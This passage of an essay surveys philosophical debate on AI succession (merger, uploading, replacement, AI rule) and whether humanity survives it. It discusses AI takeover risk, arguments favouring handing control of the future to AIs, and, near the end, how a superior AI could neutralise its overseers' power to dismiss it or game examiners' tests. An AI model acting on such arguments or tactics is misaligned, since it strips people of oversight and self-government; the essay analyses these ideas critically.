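Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent machine would not necessarily get bored, because it needs to explore only as long as exploring is useful. Once it has found a good enough option, repeating it is efficient. People enjoy novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve, and a mind with a different origin need not.

A machine civilisation could meet the values criterion, since being biologically human is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting it. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings who looked nothing like him, enjoyed things he could not imagine and lived lives he could never understand. He describes people as provincial villains if they enslave AIs on the assumption that silicon cannot be sentient. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* says that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved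 just sympathy, boredom and consciousness.

*An even deeper atheism* gives the best general argument Carlsmith knows for expecting small errors to do so much harm. Two goals that agree in familiar cases can diverge in extreme ones. For example, sweetness is a fair guide to nourishment among wild fruits, but the sweetest substance a chemist could make would not be a meal. An AI that pursued a slightly wrong goal with enormous power would search far beyond the familiar cases, and the outcome it rated highest might be no better for us than one picked at random.

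Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because it doesn't establish when the two goals diverge or by how much. He also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace, who objects that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference. Removing boredom altogether, for instance, is different from getting every value slightly wrong.

The argument also applies to human beings. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with bliss that had no connection to reality. If they kept these views on reflection, their ideal future might be worth almost nothing by Yudkowsky's standard. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, agree about most everyday choices. But with unlimited power, one group might fill the universe with bliss and the other might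 empty it. If every small difference in values is fatal, each person has reason to distrust everyone else, and even their own self a year from now. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and expects that a great many humans would do far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. If he is right, the future can still be valuable despite some differences in values, which leaves open whether an AI's differences would be of that kind.

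### Would AIs tolerate strange minds?

Like many people who are relaxed about AI successors, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, hopes for a future full of varied and curious beings who leave one another in peace. But in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he argues that AIs will not bring this about by default, because delight in strange minds is itself a value, which some humans hold because of their particular history. An AI without it would have no more reason to make room for other minds than for us. According to one reader's summary of Yudkowsky's similar view, people became kind partly because they had to trade favours and used empathy to predict one another, and machines might manage without either.

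In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted the claim in the title but disputed what Soares inferred from it about human survival. Humans, the only highly intelligent species we have observed, care at least slightly about what powerless creatures want, so Christiano saw no basis for being almost certain that AIs would lack even a trace of such concern. A trace might be enough, since an AI that controlled the galaxy could leave humans alone by giving up a trillionth of its resources. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

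Soares doubted that human kindness works this way. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same money could help fish become wiser creatures who understood friendship. Another reader hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not mind a future without chickens. Christiano answered that most people who wanted to help a creature would stop if it clearly disliked the help.

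Even if Christiano is right, his argument supports the survival of human beings more than the survival of human values. A tiny reserve for humans might satisfy the lineage criterion, but the values criterion depends on what happens in the rest of the galaxy.

### Is it fair to control our descendants?

Christiano also thought Soares had misunderstood Hanson and Sutton. In his summary, they argue that humans have benefited from earlier changes in values that their ancestors would sometimes have wanted to prevent. They also argue that we should not make huge sacrifices to ensure our own values prevail, because we would not want that if we were in the AIs' place, and that we should not assume AIs would make anything as dull as paperclips.

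Carlsmith takes this charge of unfairness seriously. In his reconstruction, Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because companies will design them for jobs that humans used to do, and because laws will restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith finds both points insufficiently argued, because an accountant can do excellent work without caring about her clients, and laws that protect humans may not hold once AIs have most of the physical power.

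Carlsmith finds Hanson's other point, about value drift among humans, more interesting. Hanson claims that our biological descendants will come to have values that would horrify us even after careful thought. Carlsmith replies that, if so, people who care about the future would have reason to seek more influence over those descendants, rather than to relax about AI.

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us. We are, but Carlsmith points out that nearly any beings would be glad of whatever gave them their values. If we accidentally created creatures who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be grateful that we had not interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad. Perhaps Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, in which case preserving it forever would have been a mistake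 by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason has had much to do with how values change, so he can't give this answer.

Influencing which beings will exist also differs from changing the minds of beings who already do. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder to a button that will create Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, has not brainwashed Sally. Carlsmith concedes that training an AI looks less innocent, because developers repeatedly alter a system that may already have preferences, which is closer to brainwashing.

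### Value lock-in

Even well-meant control could last far too long. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns of value lock-in, an event that causes one set of values to prevail for an extremely long time. In the past, rulers died and their successors changed course. An AI need not age, could copy itself exactly and might design successors that kept its goals. If a slave-owning empire had had such a system, its slaves might never have been freed. Any society today may be making equally serious mistakes without knowing which of its beliefs are wrong.

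Defenders of human values seem to risk losing fragile values if they exert too little control over the future, and preserving their own errors if they exert too much. Their best reply is that people can pass on the ability to reflect without making today's opinions permanent. Yudkowsky's metamorals serve this purpose because they include the standards by which people recognise an improvement. In 2004 he proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. MacAskill prefers to keep many cultures and political systems going, so that people can compare them and change their minds.

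Reflection does not guarantee agreement, though. One reader of Soares's post knows people who came to care only about pleasure and pain after careful thought, and finds their reasoning horrifying. Carlsmith likewise regards the hope that most people would converge as convenient and so far undefended. Someone would also have to decide who takes part, what counts as good reasoning and whether AIs have a vote. Those choices would shape the result, but later generations would still be much freer than under a list of permanent commandments.

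Leaving the outcome open also means accepting that the human species might not continue. Well-informed people might one day decide, freely and after long discussion, to have no more children and leave the world to machines that shared their deepest concerns. Williams's resisters would have grounds to object, but someone who cares only about human values would have few.

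## Merger, uploading, replacement and AI rule judged by each criterion

Few technologists say they want people to die out and leave the world to machines. Many more hope to add hardware to their brains or upload their minds to computers.

### Merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil described the best-known version of this hope in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected microscopic robots in the bloodstream to link people's brains to computers, and thought that by the 2040s the non-biological part of their intelligence would be billions of times more capable than the biological part. Kurzweil would still call such people human, because he thinks continually pushing past its limits is what defines our species. By that definition, a being could lose every other human trait and stay human as long as it kept doing so.

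In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, so people and AI should become one team. He believed the merge had already begun with smartphones and might eventually involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. Such a friendship hardly counts as a merger, since the person and the chatbot could each continue without the other. Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that raised about $250 million in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors.

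Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly to help people keep up with AI. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) quotes an Axios report that Musk recently repeated his view that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", although he also backs technology to boost the brain.

So far, implants have mostly restored abilities that illness or injury took away. Neuralink's first patient, a man paralysed below the shoulders, received a device with 1,024 electrodes in January 2024 and used it to move a cursor and play chess. The company had implanted about 20 more people by early 2026. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024 that an implant had turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy. In 2025, a Stanford team decoded some sentences that people only imagined saying, though with many more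 errors. These devices transmit what a person wants to do or say, but the person still does the thinking.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing or solving a Rubik's cube. They disagree with Musk that the slow connection between brain and computer is the main obstacle to keeping up with AI, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead of an implant. If they are right, a faster connection would not let anyone keep pace with AI, and the machine would have to do the thinking itself.

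Whether a person who merges with a machine remains in charge depends less on how much of the thinking the machine does than on whether she can still judge its results by her own standards. A judge whose implant reads the evidence, weighs the precedents and drafts the rulings could remain in charge even if her own brain did a thousandth of the work, much as a government minister can rely on a large staff, provided that she can reject a ruling and have her decision take effect. But if the implant also adjusts which rulings seem fair to her, her approval is very little evidence that she is in charge.

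Whether merger meets the values criterion depends on the answer to that question and on who can change the implant's software. A company that could update the moral sense of a million customers overnight would be a new, fast source of value drift. Merger easily meets the culture criterion. It also meets the lineage criterion for as long as people have living bodies and children descended from them. In Future A the biological lineage eventually ends, but nobody could say exactly when. Sutton counts augmented humans among the possible successors to present-day people, so by his account merger may be a form of succession too.

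### Uploading

If surgeons kept replacing parts of a brain until nothing biological remained, merger would become uploading. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers imagined replacing 1% of the brain of a man called Dave each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months the whole brain is artificial. Dave surely survives the first month, and no later month looks more dangerous than the first. If he is the same person from each month to the next, he must be the same person at the end.

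A sceptic could answer that small changes add up, just as taking away one grain of sand at a time eventually removes a heap. But the sceptic must then either pick a month in which Dave dies or accept that being Dave is a matter of degree.

Chalmers also gave a more pessimistic argument. Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts running a copy, DigiDave. Dave is still there, so DigiDave must be someone else. Killing Dave during the scan would hardly make DigiDave him, so scanning and destroying a brain looks like death followed by the creation of a replica. But Dave's prospects would not obviously change if the 100 monthly operations took a minute each, or a second, and at the fastest speeds gradual replacement is very like destroying the brain and replacing it at once. The two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about whether Dave would survive that procedure. Chalmers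 did not claim to have resolved the conflict, but he was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement and said he would be happy to use it.

The philosopher Susan Schneider is more worried. In *Artificial You* (2019) she criticises the idea that a person is a pattern of information, like a program that can run on any suitable computer. She uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with a dangerous brain condition has his mind copied into an android. The android takes up his life, and he finds that he is still in his old body, still ill. She argues that if a person were a pattern, copying it could turn one person into several, which is impossible. She adds that ordinary objects, including people, follow a continuous path through space, whereas a scan sends only information. She concludes that someone who uploads may die.

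Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this need not matter as much as it seems to. He imagined surgeons dividing his brain and putting each half into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. He could not be both of them, since they were two people. But he thought it absurd to say that having two such successors was as bad as having none. He concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person's earlier and later life. Identity usually accompanies this continuity, but we could lose identity and still keep what we care about.

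Schneider's readers may object that the two patients in Parfit's story each have half of his brain, while an upload has none of it. Parfit would not have minded, because he thought any cause of psychological continuity was good enough. It is hard to argue the point further, because some people feel that they would survive as a perfect replica and others feel that they would die.

Humanity could survive uploading whichever of them is right, just as it has survived the death of everyone who was alive in 1850. If Schneider's fears are correct, a company that sold uploading as a way to live forever would be killing its customers. But their uploads would remember the same childhoods, finish the half-written novels and perhaps mourn the people they came from. They would resemble a new generation that had learned everything the old one knew. That would satisfy the culture criterion very well. It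 would also satisfy the values criterion, at least at first, because the uploads would start out closer to what particular people care about than any AI trained only on text.

Under the lineage criterion, humanity ends when the last biological human body dies. This is so even if Chalmers is right and everyone lives on as an upload, because uploads don't continue the biological line. A biological humanist could accept that nobody had died and still say that humanity had ended.

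Starting with shared values does not ensure that humanity's values as a whole persist. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects copies of fewer than a thousand people to dominate the em population, which would give the workers employers prefer enormous influence over what humanity became. The technology also remains far off. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what neurons do.

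### Replacement by AI

Future C fails the lineage criterion because AI successors would not descend from any human body or brain. It probably meets the culture criterion if the machines keep using and developing what people taught them. The values criterion is harder to judge, because a machine can know all about human concerns without sharing any of them.

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, one that does not want what its makers want, would be a "good successor". He meant an AI that people could reasonably let take over the future. He separated this from whether the AI deserves moral concern, because a conscious AI might suffer if mistreated and still have terrible plans for the future. Christiano also gave weight to reciprocity. He thought there was a stronger case for yielding to AIs that would have been generous to creatures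 like us if they had been in our place. Testing an AI for this is difficult, since a clever one would know which answer its examiners wanted.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argued in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum that someone who cares impartially about everyone's welfare has only weak grounds for preferring a human future to one run by unaligned AIs. He reasons that the AIs may well be conscious, and that those that learn from human writing may pick up many human concerns. He also thinks humans are far from impartial, since most people spend their money on themselves and their families, and humans run factory farms. Barnett accepts that killing the people now alive would be very bad, but his argument is about who or what should exist over the next billion years.

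The main replies, some of them from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, concern what people might do with far more wealth and time to think. Most people may never become impartial, but a minority who did could use their share of the universe to do enormous good. Anyone who trusts their own moral reflection also has some reason to trust that of other humans, because their minds are similar. Training could give AIs goals that no amount of reflection would improve. These replies weaken Barnett's case but don't refute it, because nobody knows how humans or AIs would behave with that much power. They also don't settle how a good AI would compare with an indifferent human empire.

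Barnett's argument has less force for anyone who isn't impartial. Parents who want their own grandchildren to inherit the Earth aren't mistaken about welfare, and Bernard Williams would not have asked them to show that their grandchildren would make better use of it.

### Consciousness

Barnett's view also requires the AIs to be conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a technologically advanced society in which no one feels anything, "a Disneyland without children". He thought competition might produce it even if nobody intended to. Companies run by minds that rest, play and enjoy their work might lose out to companies that have removed everything that doesn't raise output. If consciousness slows a mind down, it could gradually disappear while the economy boomed.

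A world populated only by machines that felt nothing would pose a serious problem for the culture criterion. The machines could publish physics papers and compose string quartets for ever, and humanity would count as surviving unless the criterion required conscious beings. Such a world would fail the values criterion by almost anyone's standard.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so valuable that people should be glad to let it decide the future of life. He says it must be conscious and autopoietic, meaning that it can keep creating itself and developing new abilities. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that Faggella opposes tormenting and destroying human beings but is open to their eventually being replaced. At a symposium he held on the idea in New York in September 2025, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that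 AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that most of the room disagreed.

Neither of Faggella's conditions refers to anything human, so an AI that had never read a human sentence, and whose joys we could not recognise, might meet both. He may be right that such a successor would be worth having, but it would not count as humanity's survival under any of the three criteria.

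Nobody has a reliable way to check even the first condition. A chatbot's report that it has feelings is poor evidence, because it learned to talk from people who have them. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their colleagues therefore examine how the systems work inside. In work published in 2025, they list the kinds of processing that are important in each of several scientific theories of consciousness and check which of these an AI has. The method assumes that the right sort of computation is enough for consciousness, and it shares the weaknesses of the theories. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium reported an experiment that recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they viewed images. Supporters of two leading theories had agreed on predictions in advance, and the results contradicted important predictions of both.

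In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic artificially activated concepts inside language models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models named the concept about a fifth of the time. That suggests a limited and unreliable ability to monitor their own states, which a system might have without feeling anything.

Some researchers doubt that computation is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, and in 2026 Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argued that a program can simulate consciousness but can't produce it. If either is right, neither uploads nor AI successors would be conscious. Chalmers argues for the opposite view by imagining that surgeons replace a man's neurons one by one with working substitutes. The man would go on describing the bright red of a tomato exactly as before. If the substitutes couldn't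 support consciousness, either his experience would fade while he sincerely reported that it hadn't, or it would vanish all at once with the loss of a single neuron. Chalmers finds both so implausible that he expects the experience to remain. His argument gives some reason to think uploads would be conscious, but much less reason to think an AI successor would be, because nobody has copied the organisation of a brain in building it.

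Opinion on AI consciousness is as unsettled as the theory. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of AI scientists and members of the American public. The median scientist saw a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's figures were 30% and 60%. These are guesses about a property no one can measure, but they make it reckless either to assume that AI successors would be conscious or to treat them as mere equipment.

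### Sharing the world

People could share resources with AIs rather than keep everything or give everything away. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider AIs that could get far more happiness than humans could from the same resources. Giving these AIs everything might produce the most welfare, but it would leave people with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that giving them 99.99% would be nearly as good for the AIs. The remaining 0.01% could still make people very rich if the economy had grown enough.

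This arrangement would meet the lineage criterion. It would also make the question about consciousness less pressing, since a mistake about AI minds would no longer end humanity's existence. But the arrangement would last only as long as the promise behind it was kept. Torres's doubts about coexistence apply here too, since a population with one ten-thousandth of the wealth could not enforce that promise.

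### AI rule

People could also remain numerous and prosperous while AI made the decisions. This prospect, Future D, set off a public quarrel about "handover" in the autumn of 2026. Teslo attacks the idea, and her main example is an essay by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander describes several versions of handover, and Teslo thinks he prefers the one he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He asks why they shouldn't just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

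The case for AI rule depends partly on the alternative. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an open letter in which Alexander wrote that a permanent ban on AI smarter than people would condemn civilisation to a permanent childhood or "an early grave". If an AI were wiser and kinder than every government, human leaders who overruled it would usually make things worse.

Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was that benevolent. She also asks where most of humanity would have a chance to consent, what democracy would mean afterwards, and how people would still be useful to one another. Her objections to the outcome hold even if the AI never makes a mistake. Healthy, well-fed people would go on having children, so the lineage criterion would be fully met, but they would have no real control over their civilisation's direction.

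Jack Despain Zhou (2026) argues in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* that every person and every society contains several conflicting wills, so there is no single, consistent will for a machine to carry out. He adds that a permanent settlement between these wills would create permanent losers. This also counts against Yudkowsky's hope that an AI could act on what humanity would want after reflection. Zhou may overstate the case, because many people who disagree about religion and money agree that children shouldn't starve, and an AI could do a great deal of good by acting on such agreement. His argument is stronger against giving one AI the final say on everything.

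Mowshowitz points out that his AI coding assistant already makes decisions. Delegating decisions this way hands over control only if people can no longer dismiss the AI. A town may never question the engineer who runs its waterworks, but it keeps control of its water supply as long as it can dismiss her. Likewise, a society could let AI run hospitals, courts and even most of the economy while still governing itself. But an AI much cleverer than its supervisors could make their power to dismiss it meaningless, by persuading them never to use that power or by making its removal too damaging.

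AI companies deny that they plan a handover. After Axios reported that many people at Anthropic favoured giving superintelligent AI some of humanity's decision-making power, Dario Amodei denied wanting to surrender human control. Mowshowitz finds this consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing suggests the opposite and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. What Amodei privately wants may matter less than whether anyone has another plan. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative to a handover that is less likely to fail, which is not to build superintelligence.

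Most Americans seem to dislike the prospect of AI rule. In October 2026, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* reported an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important that the government ensure AI stays under human control. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked slightly more than 2,000 adults about specific futures. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Torres claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose an AI takeover. The American figures show a clear majority against one, but not near-unanimity. These polls also asked about who should govern, so they are only indirect evidence of whether people would accept replacement.

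If people still wanted to govern themselves after careful thought, AI rule would fail the values criterion in at least one important respect, however comfortable it was. A perfectly aligned AI might notice this and decline to rule. Similarly, Zhou half hopes that a machine given "the pen that writes the story of our species" would hand it back.

People might also come to like the arrangement. Children who had never known elections might find voting on a war or a budget as odd as most people now find trial by combat. If Carlsmith's argument about gratitude for inherited values is right, their contentment would be weak evidence that the arrangement was good.
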